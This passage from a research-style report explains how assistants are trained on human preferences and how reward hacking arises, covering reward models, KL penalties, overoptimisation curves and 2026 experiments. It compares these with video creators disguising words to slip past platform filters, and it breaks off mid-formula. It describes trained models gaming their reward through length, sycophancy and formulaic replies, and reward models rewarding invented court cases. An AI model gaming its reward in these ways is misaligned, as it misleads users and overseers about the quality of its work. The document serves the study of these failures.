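# Reward hacking in assistants trained on human preferences, compared with people gaming a fixed rule

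## How assistants are trained on preferences, and what counts as reward hacking

A preference-trained assistant, of which ChatGPT is the best known, is a language model that a developer has tuned to give answers people tend to prefer. The developer wants accurate, useful answers but can't measure those qualities directly, so it relies on a score that predicts which answers people will rate highly. Reward hacking occurs when tuning raises the score without improving the quality of the answers. The result looks similar when people game a rule by following its letter while defeating its purpose. How alike the two are depends a good deal on where the score comes from.

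### From written examples to a single score

The usual way to train assistants on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Later papers still cite the description in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The OpenAI team started with GPT-3, which had learned only to predict the next piece of text on a web page. It often made up facts or ignored users' requests.

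The team hired about 40 contractors and had them write good answers to a range of prompts. This first stage used around 13,000 prompts. GPT-3 was then trained on the examples with ordinary supervised learning, which taught it to imitate the contractors' answers. All the later training stages build on the resulting model.

In the second stage, the contractors acted as raters, people who compare or score answers for training. A model wrote several answers to each prompt, and a rater ranked four to nine of them. One prompt can yield many comparisons, since a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. The team then fitted a reward model to the raters' rankings for 33,000 prompts. The reward model is a second language model, altered to take a prompt and an answer and output one number.

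A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects the numbers to the choices. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 1.0. The gap is 0.5, e^(−0.5) is about 0.61, and 1 divided by 1.61 is about 0.62, so the formula predicts that A wins about 62% of comparisons. The prediction is 50% with no gap and 88% with a gap of 2. Because the prediction depends only on the gap, adding ten points to every score would not change it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they shifted the scale so that the answers the contractors wrote averaged 0.

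Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.47 if the rater chose A and 0.97 if the rater chose B. A less probable choice produces a larger loss and so changes the scores more.

It is hard to reduce this much judgement to one number. Raters who supplied the training data agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Nathan Lambert's textbook on the method, adds that preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, and can be cyclic. Bradley-Terry cannot represent a cycle, because if raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce those preferences. Still, the scores generalise to new raters. When Ouyang and colleagues trained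 reward models on data from four fifths of their raters and tested them on the remaining fifth, the models predicted 69.6% of choices correctly, compared with 72.4% for the raters whose data they were trained on.

### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

In the third stage, the language model under training, which researchers call the policy, writes an answer to a new prompt. The reward model scores the answer without human raters, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a common current version, in which the policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. If three answers score 1, 2 and 6, the average is 3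 and the differences are −2, −1 and +3. Training then makes the third answer more likely and the other two less likely.

At this stage the policy receives scores for its answers, but no examples of good answers and no reasons for the scores. Training strengthens any feature that correlates with higher scores, whether or not raters cared about it. Such features can include length and sycophancy, which means endorsing or flattering the user when accuracy or sound judgement calls for something else.

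The reward model is also least trustworthy on answers unlike those it was fitted to, and reinforcement learning tends to lead toward such answers. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a prompt x and an answer y, the quantity that training maximises is

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_start(y | x) ).

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives the answer, π_start(y | x) is the starting model's probability of giving it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer has become 20 times more likely than it was under the starting model, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 3. With β at 0.1, the penalty is about 0.3, so the reward model's score must be that much higher to offset it. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's answers have moved from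 the starting model's. A smaller β allows heavier optimisation pressure, meaning that training can push answers further from the starting point toward high scores.

Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty specifically to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) tested how much such a penalty can matter. They trained a language model against a small reward model and used a larger, more robust one as a stand-in for the true reward. The starting model scored 16.37 on the larger model's scale. Training lowered the score to 9.16 without a penalty and raised it to 16.81 with the KL penalty. A different penalty, the chi-squared divergence, did slightly better at 16.94, which the researchers attribute to its growing much faster as an answer becomes unusual. These results use the β that scored best on the larger model for each penalty,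 and a developer without access to the true reward cannot choose β that way.

*The RLHF Book* describes preference tuning as one of three parts of tuning a modern assistant, alongside supervised examples and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A verifiable reward is a score from an automatic check, such as a unit test for a program or a known answer to a mathematics problem. Baldo and colleagues regard these rewards as the standard by 2026, partly because developers can train against them for much longer. For the many tasks that have no such check, developers increasingly write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have another language model judge whether an answer meets each one. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), this approach depends strongly on how well that second model judges.

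Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, give a recipe for combining rubric marks, program checks and an overall mark into one reward. They cite technical reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as signs that large developers use similar recipes. Suppose a user asks for a product description of at most 100 words. A language model marks the answer "yes", "part" or "no" on each criterion of a rubric, worth 1, 0.5 and 0. If the rubric has three equally weighted criteria and the answer gets one mark of each kind, the average is 0.5. The answer also passes a program's length check, which scores 1. A language model then gives the whole answer 8 out of 10, or 0.8. With equal weights, the reward is (0.5 + 1 + 0.8) / 3, or about 0.77. In this recipe, the overall mark takes the place of a reward model. Baldo and colleagues argue for keeping the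 reward model in open-ended work, because a rubric covers only what its writers thought to include, and raters' choices can carry information that is hard to spell out.

Here, "grader" means anything that scores a model's output, whether a reward model, a checking program or another language model.

### Proxies and the definition of reward hacking

The true objective is what the developer wants, and the proxy is the measurable score that stands in for it. Informally, reward hacking happens when training raises the proxy while results on the true objective stay the same or get worse. Goodhart's law, which goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 paper on British monetary policy, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* applies this to reward models and explains that developers need a proxy that is easier to measure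 than human judgement, but have to be careful not to optimise it too much.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, supplied the first formal definition. A policy, in their setting, is any way of choosing actions, and J is the score it earns on average. A proxy is hackable, relative to a true objective and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

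J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In words, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true objective. If the set contains no such pair, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at one point. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms on the proxy (1 to 0) but lower on the true objective (1 to 2). If the robot earns reward for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable even though it ignores the kitchen, because none of the eight possible cleaning plans scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true objective.

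That safety disappears once the robot is allowed to act at random. Suppose a robot that always cleans only the kitchen, earning 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true objective, switches to tossing a coin and cleaning only the attic on heads and nothing on tails. It now earns 0.5 on both on average, so its proxy score has risen while its true score has fallen.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is the general situation. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, a proxy is unhackable over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true objective does or if one of the two scores is the same for every policy. (The paper's abstract mentions only the second, trivial case, which has led to some loose retellings.) This is because average scores change smoothly as behaviours are mixed, so the right mixture can turn almost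 any difference in what the two scores reward into a reversed ranking somewhere. The result still holds when only policies that already do well are considered, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness. For a finite list of policies, however, as long as at least two behave differently, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable without ranking all the policies as the true objective does.

Language models choose their words by sampling from probabilities, so they are randomized policies, like the coin-tossing robot. The theorem shows only that, somewhere among all possible policies, there are two that the proxy and true rewards rank in opposite orders. Training may never reach them, so it doesn't follow that every assistant is hacking its reward. The definition is also symmetric, so a dishwashing reward counts as hackable if the robot could have solved climate change instead of washing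 dishes. Skalse and colleagues give this example and concede that their definition is arguably too strict.

Laidlaw and colleagues agree with the last point and propose a replacement definition. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true objective in the behaviour they have seen so far. Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when a proxy correlates with the true objective under some base policy, such as the starting model in RLHF, but a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the true objective than that base policy did. In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers, and average speed is the proxy for short commutes. Higher average speed goes with shorter commutes under ordinary human driving, but self-driving cars optimised for speed block the on-ramps, so highway traffic speeds up while drivers on the ramps wait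 indefinitely. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the same definition and describes it as the less strict of the two definitions.

### Where the term stops

Some bad answers are plain errors that come from the model's limitations rather than from reward hacking. Ouyang and colleagues found that their tuned models made up information in 21% of answers to tasks such as summarisation, where the prompt contained everything needed, compared with 41% for untuned GPT-3. Training had made the fault rarer, and those figures give no evidence that the reward favoured the inventions that remained. A fault that becomes more common as the reward score rises is a better sign of reward hacking. The same team also noticed long, hedging answers to simple questions, which are harder to classify because people comparing answers may well prefer cautious ones.

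Achieving a badly chosen goal is also different from reward hacking. If a company wants people to spend more hours in conversation, rewards exactly that and gets it, the outcome may be bad for users, but the reward still matches the company's true objective. Laidlaw and colleagues make a related point with an extreme case, in which the reward is the true objective with its sign reversed. Such a reward will produce terrible behaviour, but it was never a reasonable proxy for the objective.

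This distinction is less clear in real projects. During training, Ouyang and colleagues had raters put helpfulness first, even when a request was potentially harmful. In the final evaluation, they had raters put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what they really cared about. An assistant that helped with a harmful request would have met the training instructions but failed the evaluation. Whether that counts as reward hacking depends on which set of instructions one takes to express what the developers wanted. The more natural reading is that the training instructions were at fault, since the raters would have followed them and the reward model would have correctly predicted the raters' preferences.

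Researchers also differ in how broadly they use the term "reward hacking". The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists reward gaming, specification gaming, reward overoptimisation, goal misgeneralisation and reward tampering as synonyms or near relatives. The paper by Skalse and colleagues appeared at the NeurIPS conference under another title, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*. It treats tampering, where a system corrupts the process that produces its reward, as a special case of hacking.

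From here on, this report uses the informal definition, in which reward hacking occurs when the proxy goes up while the true objective stays the same or goes down. This must actually have happened during training or selection, so a proxy that is merely hackable does not qualify. The definition is broader than the one in *Correlated Proxies* because it includes an assistant that improves, peaks and then declines, even if it ends up somewhat better than the model it started from. Someone deciding when to stop training needs to detect that decline.

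A person games a rule when they deliberately exploit a gap between the rule's purpose and its wording or enforcement. The rule may be a tax law, a platform's rules on what users may post, or the formula behind a league table. Skalse and colleagues mention universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and raise their ratings. Someone in such an admissions office knows what selectivity is supposed to indicate and rejects the applicant anyway. Rule gaming requires this knowledge, so a person who defeats a rule's purpose by misreading it is not gaming it. The formal definition of a hackable proxy requires only that two scores rank two policies in opposite order, regardless of knowledge or intent.

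## People who evade a content policy: video creators on TikTok and Douyin

Creators on video platforms game content policies daily by disguising words that they think a filter will catch. A content policy is a platform's rules on what users may post. Researchers have asked creators why they disguise words and have counted the disguised words in a large collection of videos.

### How platforms write and enforce their rules

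Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, opens each section of its rules with the section's aims, then lists what it forbids and what needs more context, as Meta's *Policies* explains. The specific rules can differ from the aims. In 2018, Facebook's public rule was to remove content that "glorifies violence" or celebrates suffering. To help reviewers apply it consistently, the company listed 18 types of content to remove, including images of visible internal organs and of charred people. A reviewer can spot an internal organ much more easily than glorification, but a war reporter's photograph may show an organ without glorifying violence.

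The example comes from a note that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, published in November 2018. Its text appears in Facebook's *info FB nav misinfo working group call* (2020), an email that a Dutch ministry later released. Zuckerberg also wrote that the policy team met every few weeks to discuss changes to the rules, and that for some types of content reviewers were wrong more than one time in ten.

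TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), filed with the state's attorney general, describes how the company enforces its rules. Software checks each video before it goes up, using signals such as keywords, images, titles, descriptions and sound. If the software finds nothing, the video appears. If it finds a likely violation, it removes the video when confidence is high and otherwise sends it to a human moderator. For written text, the software searches for listed keywords and variations on them, and a language-processing model helps with words that are hateful only in some contexts. Moderators also review user reports, appeals and videos that become popular, and safety staff add new keywords as needed.

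A creator who breaks the rules can receive a warning, have the video removed, temporarily lose some features or lose the account. TikTok says it gives a reason for each removal and allows an appeal. It can also leave a video online but keep it out of the For You feed (the app's stream of recommended videos) and make it harder to find in search. Creators call it "shadowbanning" when they think a platform has hidden their videos without telling them.

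From January to March 2026, TikTok removed about 184 million videos worldwide, or roughly 0.5% of uploads, according to the South African news site IT-Online. Software took down 178 million of them. TikTok later reinstated 8.8 million of the removed videos, or 4.8%. The true error rate is probably higher, because some creators will not have appealed wrongful removals.

### What creators believe about the filter

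Algospeak is the practice of altering or replacing words so that moderation software won't recognise them. Creators write "seggs" for sex, "le$bean" for lesbian and "unalive" for kill, or use a corn emoji for porn.

Klug, Steen and Yurechko interviewed 19 TikTok creators in the summer of 2022 for *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* (2023). They listed 70 algospeak terms, searched TikTok for videos that used them, and messaged 198 of the creators. Everyone they interviewed therefore already used algospeak, so the interviews help to explain the habit but can't show how common it is. Fifteen of the 19 lived in the United States, and their followings ranged from 14,000 to 554,100.

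Most of the creators had already received violation notices. TikTok had removed their videos, temporarily stopped some of them from uploading and banned a few of their accounts. They formed theories about how the filter worked from these penalties, from trial and error and from watching what other creators avoided. Most concluded that TikTok searches written text for keywords. Several thought that it also scanned the audio, and one sex educator began whispering words like "vulva". A pole-dancing creator came to believe that TikTok had a secret list of unapproved words after it deleted the sound from a video that mentioned a sex toy.

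Many of the creators complained that the software ignored context. One, who made educational videos about sexual assault, wrote the word "harassment" on screen, and TikTok removed the video for harassment. When the creator partly disguised the word, the material stayed up. Others said that TikTok left hateful or explicit videos up while removing sex education, and some creators of LGBTQ+ videos thought the platform was biased against them.

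All of this rests on the creators' own accounts. The researchers accepted that the videos were harmless and had no access to TikTok's records, so they couldn't tell a keyword match from a malicious report or a moderator's mistake. A disguised word that gets through is also weak evidence that the plain word would have failed, especially if the filter is as erratic as the creators said. A few interviewees suspected that some creators blamed shadowbanning for videos that had just done badly, and one called algospeak a "hyper-paranoid kind of language".

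Many creators had also noticed that the software began to detect their workarounds. They found that respellings such as "s3x" stopped working sooner than new words such as "unalive", and some had switched to emojis and gestures. This fits TikTok's description of software that searches for variations on listed keywords. Some creators wrote "fake body" over videos of themselves in revealing clothes, hoping that the filter would not count the videos as nudity.

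Evasion also made the videos worse. Klug and Yurechko report that a sex educator complained of spending more time dodging the "little community guidelines bot" than making content that was "genuine and helpful". Some creators said their audiences enjoyed the code words as a joke, but several still resented having to use them. Code words can also confuse viewers. In BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025), the comedian Alex Pearlman recalls that TikTok took down several of his videos about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in one day and rejected his appeals. He started calling Epstein "the Island Man", but he says much of an audience won't know who such a name refers to.

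### Counting disguised words in 200,000 videos

Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, measured how often creators disguise words in Chinese film-recap videos, in which a narrator retells a film over captioned clips. The dataset contained 200,913 videos from 96 YouTube channels, at least 73 of which also posted on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, usually to far more followers. Films often involve killing and crime, so these captions probably contain more disguised words than captions on, for example, videos about pets.

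The creators change the captions but not the narration, often by replacing a Chinese character with the first letter of its pronunciation. In a recap of *The Hobbit*, for example, the creator replaced the second character of "elf" (*jing ling*) with the letter L. Zhao extracted the captions with text-recognition software and used a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to find possible disguised terms and guess the original words. Zhao then checked the guesses by hand and kept 2,067 disguised terms. The method misses emojis, omitted words and substitutes written in ordinary characters, so the counts are a lower bound.

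About 80% of the channels disguised at least one word, but only 15% of the videos contained one. Zhao defines the alteration rate as the number of times a word appears in disguise divided by the number of times it appears at all. Words about killing appeared 20,802 times in disguise and 356,856 times in plain form, which gives

20,802 / (20,802 + 356,856) = 5.5%.

That was the highest rate of any topic, ahead of drugs and poison (4.3%) and weapons (3.5%). Even so, creators wrote words about killing plainly about 19 times out of 20. Channels varied widely, and about 30% of them disguised more than a tenth of the listed words they used.

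Creators also disguised words such as "first" and "most" more than 10,000 times. Chinese advertising law forbids absolute claims such as "the best", and platforms enforce the ban on merchants, but someone retelling a film is usually not selling anything. Liang Li, a vice president of Douyin, has said the restriction applies only to e-commerce. He also said it is a rumour that people have to write *mi* ("rice") when they mean money.

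Zhao had no record of what Douyin suppressed. As a rough guide to what creators believe, Zhao took a 5% sample of the captions, replaced the disguised words with the originals, and ran the text through two commercial tools that creators use to check for risky language. Creators had disguised 171 words in the sample, and the tools flagged 61 of them, or 36%. One tool also flagged 947 words that creators had not disguised, and the other flagged 3,116. The companies that sell these tools have a reason to warn too often, and neither tool is Douyin's filter. The mismatch is therefore better evidence that people disagree about which words Douyin suppresses than a measure of how wrong the creators are.

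Zhao concludes that algospeak depends on what users believe about moderation rather than on what platforms actually moderate. The study supports the claim about users' beliefs better than the claim about actual moderation. Creators keep disguising words that Douyin has publicly said are fine, but Zhao couldn't check whether Douyin really allows them.

The study's results on advertising suggest that creators weigh the risk. Zhao expected creators with money at stake to disguise more words, but the rate was 1.26 percentage points lower in videos where the creator read out an advertisement, after allowing for caption length, audience size and differences between channels. Creators did disguise superlatives more often in these videos, at 3.0% compared with 2.2% in other videos that the same channels posted on the same day. For words about the police, the rate was 1.3% in videos with advertisements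 and 3.3% in the others. Creators may have taken more care with the words that advertising law covers, though Zhao can't explain why they took less care with the rest. Only 498 videos contained such an advertisement, so the figures for individual topics could easily change with more data.

A belief about moderation can also spread because acting on it seems to work. In August 2025 thousands of people posted about a "music festival" in Los Angeles to refer to the protests against immigration raids, because they expected platforms to hide the news. The linguist Adam Aleksic, quoted by BBC News, says there was no evidence that platforms were hiding it. In his account, viewers liked being in on the joke, so the coded videos did better than plain ones, and their success persuaded people that the censorship was real.

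YouTube, Meta and TikTok all told the BBC that they have no lists of banned words. TikTok told California that it does use keyword lists, though a match may lead to a closer look rather than a ban. Creators have other reasons to be suspicious. Documents leaked in 2019 showed that TikTok had told moderators to suppress videos from users who were "ugly", poor or disabled. TikTok said at the time that this had been a blunt measure against bullying and that it had dropped the practice.

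### What creators know, and whether they break the rule's purpose

Creators bring their own goals to the platform. The sex educator who told viewers to "use these rubber bands on your eggplant" wanted them to use condoms, and would have wanted that without TikTok. Only the wording depended on what the educator believed about the filter. People can act on such a belief even when it is wrong, as the music festival shows. The creators in the interviews also knew they were evading something and could explain which words they had changed and why. If they misjudged the filter, the platform penalized their own accounts.

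Creators could also stop posting about a subject. Pearlman noticed that fewer big accounts spoke directly about Epstein after the removals. Zhao found hardly any disguised references to Xi Jinping or to LGBTQ topics, and suspects that creators avoid those subjects altogether because the penalties could be severe. Nobody can assume that a language model under training would weigh a penalty and give up, as a person can.

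It is less clear that these creators are defeating the purpose of the rule. If their videos were within TikTok's guidelines, as they maintained, then they exploited a gap in enforcement by getting past the filter, but the result was the one the written policy called for. Other people use the same trick to post content that a policy prohibits. Zhao cites research from 2016 on Instagram communities that promoted eating disorders, in which users varied their spelling to escape restrictions and the communities grew stronger. An altered spelling doesn't show whether a post breaks the policy, so someone has to look at the post itself.

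### Posts just inside the line

People can also push against a content policy without disguise, by posting material that is as close to the limit as the rules allow. Platforms call this borderline content. In his 2018 note, Zuckerberg wrote that the closer a post comes to the limit, the more people engage with it on average, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. His examples were revealing photographs that stop short of nudity and offensive posts that don't meet the definition of hate speech. He attributed the finding to the company's own research but gave no figures.

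Some people suggested that Facebook should forbid more. Zuckerberg replied that the pattern seemed to appear wherever the company drew the line, so a stricter rule would leave people with the same incentive to approach the new limit. Facebook instead trained software to recognise borderline posts and show them to fewer people the closer they came to the limit. This was meant to remove the reward for approaching it. But creators then face a second standard, vaguer than the written one, and may find it hard to tell whether a post was demoted or just unpopular.

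Meta has since changed this approach. It first published its rules on reduced distribution in September 2021, in Facebook's *Sharing Our Content Distribution Guidelines*. Two years later it withdrew the guideline on borderline content. The only reason listed in the change log of Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines* is that Meta now takes a "personalized ranking approach". In July 2025 Meta removed fourteen more guidelines, including those on ad farms and sensational health posts. It still reduces the reach of some content for everyone, and the size of the reduction can depend on how often the poster has broken the rules, according to Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*.

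The written rules have changed too. Hendrix (2025) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations* that Zuckerberg was lifting some restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender, after complaining of "too many mistakes and too much censorship".

A content policy is only loosely fixed, because its wording and enforcement can change at different speeds. In April 2026 TikTok told California that its Community Guidelines hadn't changed since its previous report, but its staff can add keywords whenever they see a need. A creator whose spelling worked last month may therefore face a different filter today, even though the written rule is the same.

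## A counsellor and a story writer trained on a reward model for too long

A language model in reinforcement learning usually faces the same reward model for the whole run, whereas a TikTok creator has to keep up with a changing filter. Any feature that the reward model overvalues therefore keeps earning reward. In October 2026 Baldo and colleagues, most of whom work for the health-care company Sword Health, reported the effect on two models, one that replies to people in counselling conversations and one that writes short stories. Both improved for a while and then got worse, though their reward-model scores kept rising.

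### Two models and their reward models

Both models started as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open language model that Alibaba had already tuned for general use. The counselling model got extra supervised training in clinically appropriate replies. Each model then went through 200 steps of reinforcement learning. At every step it wrote 16 answers to each of 32 prompts, or about 100,000 answers over the full run.

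The counselling prompts came from 10,000 samples of real conversations, which the company anonymised and keeps private. The reward model for this task is also private. It learned from about 30,000 comparisons that the company derived from clinical psychologists' annotations.

The story writer's reward model is public. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, built it from the votes of Reddit users, who post stories in response to a writing prompt and upvote the ones they like. They trained it on 43,827 pairs of stories, each pair written for the same prompt. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and kept a pair only if the winner had a clear lead and was posted later than the loser, so that extra time to collect votes couldn't explain the lead. The best reward models trained this way pick the readers' favourite in 78% of test pairs.

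Neither reward model could show whether the answers were really improving, so Baldo and colleagues used outside benchmarks to stand in for the true objective. For counselling, they used *MindEval*, which Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025) designed with clinical psychologists. One language model plays a patient with a detailed life story, the model under test plays the counsellor, and a third language model marks the whole conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. For the stories, they used EQ-Bench Creative Writing, in which a language model marks 96 stories on 22 criteria to produce a score out of 100.

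### Rising scores and worsening answers

When the counsellor was trained with the reward model alone, its MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and had fallen to 3.37 by step 200. The story writer's benchmark score fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8. If the benchmarks track quality, these declines are the result of reward hacking.

The answers also became repetitive. When Baldo and colleagues ran successive versions of the counsellor on the same 1,000 unseen conversations, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt had asked for. (ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins is a similar case in a deployed product.)

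In one conversation, someone said they had met their wife after her dentist's appointment and eaten ice cream with her. The counsellor trained on the reward model alone praised the way the person had "framed" this and asked, "What was she like on that first date?" It had mistaken an afternoon with a spouse for the start of a relationship. The researchers chose this example, so we can't tell from it how common such mistakes were.

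MindEval's marks on separate criteria show that the counsellor became formulaic much more than it became clinically wrong. One criterion covers faults typical of AI systems, such as unnatural or formulaic replies. Its mark fell from 3.29 at the counsellor's best point to an average of 2.52 over the last quarter of training, which accounts for about half of the total decline across the five criteria. The mark for clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 to 3.54.

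Language models, not people, gave all of these marks. To save money, Baldo and colleagues used one model, GLM 5.2, as both the patient and the judge in MindEval, and as the judge of the stories. They then had two other language models re-mark the same counselling conversations, and both sets of marks showed the same early peak and decline. They report no such check for the stories.

Agreement with human experts is harder to establish. Pombal and colleagues asked four psychologists to mark 60 conversations and compared their marks with those of an earlier judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of marks rank the conversations in the same order and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Tau was 0.38 between the judge and the psychologists' average, and between 0.12 and 0.39 for pairs of psychologists. The judge therefore agreed with the psychologists about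 as well as they agreed with each other, but agreement was fairly low in both cases. MindEval also comes from Sword Health, and three people worked on both papers.

### Why the true score peaks

Researchers had known about this rise and fall for years. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 OpenAI paper by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, measured it under more controlled conditions. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people and treated its score as the true one. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. It labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used those labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and scored the results with the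 gold model.

They applied the optimisation pressure in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score, without any further training. For both methods they measured d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. With R for the gold score, set to 0 at the start, the curves that fitted best were

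best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − c · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − c · log d).

The number a sets how fast the true score climbs at first, and c sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Both must be fitted separately for each method and reward model. If a is 1 and c is 0.25 for best-of-n, the true score is 0.75 at a distance of 1, reaches its peak of 1 at a distance of 2, drops to 0.75 at 3 and is back to 0 at 4. A distance of 2 corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers, and a distance of 3 to the best of about 22,000.

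For reinforcement learning, the curve peaks where log d = a/c − 1 and returns to its starting level where log d = a/c, about 2.7 times as far from the starting model. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They warn that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting model.

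For the true score to fall, the reward model has to be systematically wrong about the answers that optimisation leads to. Random error alone would only slow the rise. Suppose the proxy is the true score plus unrelated noise, and the noise varies as much as the true score. Picking answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise, so about half of each gain in the proxy is a real gain in quality.

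Gao and colleagues use length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and optimisation will then produce answers longer than any in the data. They had seen optimised models write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem, although reward models fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty worked much like stopping early, because the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy was about the same with or without it. This is compatible with the benefit Laidlaw and colleagues found, since a policy held near its starting point may never get far enough for the gold score to decline. Gao and colleagues point out that their result may depend on the training settings. Baldo and colleagues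 also trained with a KL term, and both of their models still declined.

The gold model was itself a reward model, so the experiment leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what people want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It measured success by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers. Correcting for length did not reduce the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

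### Length, style and other flaws in reward models

Length bias is common because length often goes with quality and is easy to detect. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) traces such biases to two causes that reinforce each other: raters' choices are noisy and inconsistent, and neural networks tend to learn whatever simple feature predicts those choices. In their survey, Wang and colleagues call these simple features "survivor features", because they remain when training reduces many kinds of judgement to one number.

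Fein and colleagues had tried to remove the length bias from their story data. The longer story had won in 65% of their original pairs, so they discarded pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. A reward model they trained without this step, as a test, scored the longer story higher in most cases. But by step 25 of one of Baldo and colleagues' runs, a language model reviewing the stories had flagged high-scoring ones of well over 2,000 words. Stories in the benchmark average about 550 words, and Fein and colleagues had excluded the longest ones. Balancing the pairs corrected the bias among stories of ordinary length, but the reward model had no examples of stories several times longer.

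*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested for flaws other than length. Its RewardHackBench has 1,203 pairs of answers, each with one sound answer and one that has a specific fault, covering 13 kinds of fault. For the 784 pairs on law and compliance, two New York attorneys wrote or revised the questions and sound answers, GPT-5-mini added the faults, and three law students reviewed the results. The faulty answers were on average only 1% longer than the sound ones. The other 419 pairs came from an existing benchmark on following instructions.

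Eight open reward models, with between 0.6 billion and 20 billion parameters, gave the sound answer the higher score in 68% to 84% of the test pairs. Guessing would give 50%. Each model did much worse on some faults than on others. One scored the sound answer higher only 21% of the time when the faulty version had lost its caveats, such as "likely" or "in most cases". Another did so 34% of the time when the faulty version cited invented court cases, although the largest model reached 98% on the same fault. Seven of the eight were below 70% when the faulty answer left out part of a legal test. The benchmark also includes reasoning slanted toward the outcome the user wants, a form of sycophancy.

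Larger models weren't reliably better, since the one with 20 billion parameters did worse overall than two of the smaller ones. Liu and colleagues listed the three or four legal faults that each model handled worst, and all eight lists included lost caveats and missing parts of a legal test. Other weaknesses, such as the one for invented court cases, varied from model to model. These results show only that the reward models can be hacked. GPT-5-mini wrote the legal faults on request, and Liu and colleagues didn't train a policy to see whether it would find them.

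A reward model turns an answer into a long list of numbers and computes the score as a weighted sum of them. To repair the model, Liu and colleagues found which combinations of those numbers distinguished sound answers from faulty ones that the model had scored too highly, and removed the weight on those combinations. On the faults they targeted, the rate of correct choices rose by 21 percentage points on average. Duan and colleagues also rebuild the reward model, making each score depend on a few separate factors so that accidental features have less influence. Both repairs are made before a policy is trained to get high scores.

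### Penalties that change during training

Baldo and colleagues instead left the reward model alone and corrected for its flaws while the policy was training. Every five steps, GLM 5.2 reviews 32 of the policy's recent answers, two from each of 16 groups. Given each answer's score and whether it was above or below its group's average, GLM 5.2 looks for bad habits among the high-scoring answers. If it finds one in at least two groups, it writes a short description, which becomes a new penalty unless an existing one covers the habit. A smaller language model then checks every new answer against the active penalties. Each penalty lasts until its habit no longer appears in the sampled answers.

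For a prompt x and an answer y at step t, the reward becomes

r_t(x, y) = r_RM(x, y) − λ · Σ h_j(x, y).

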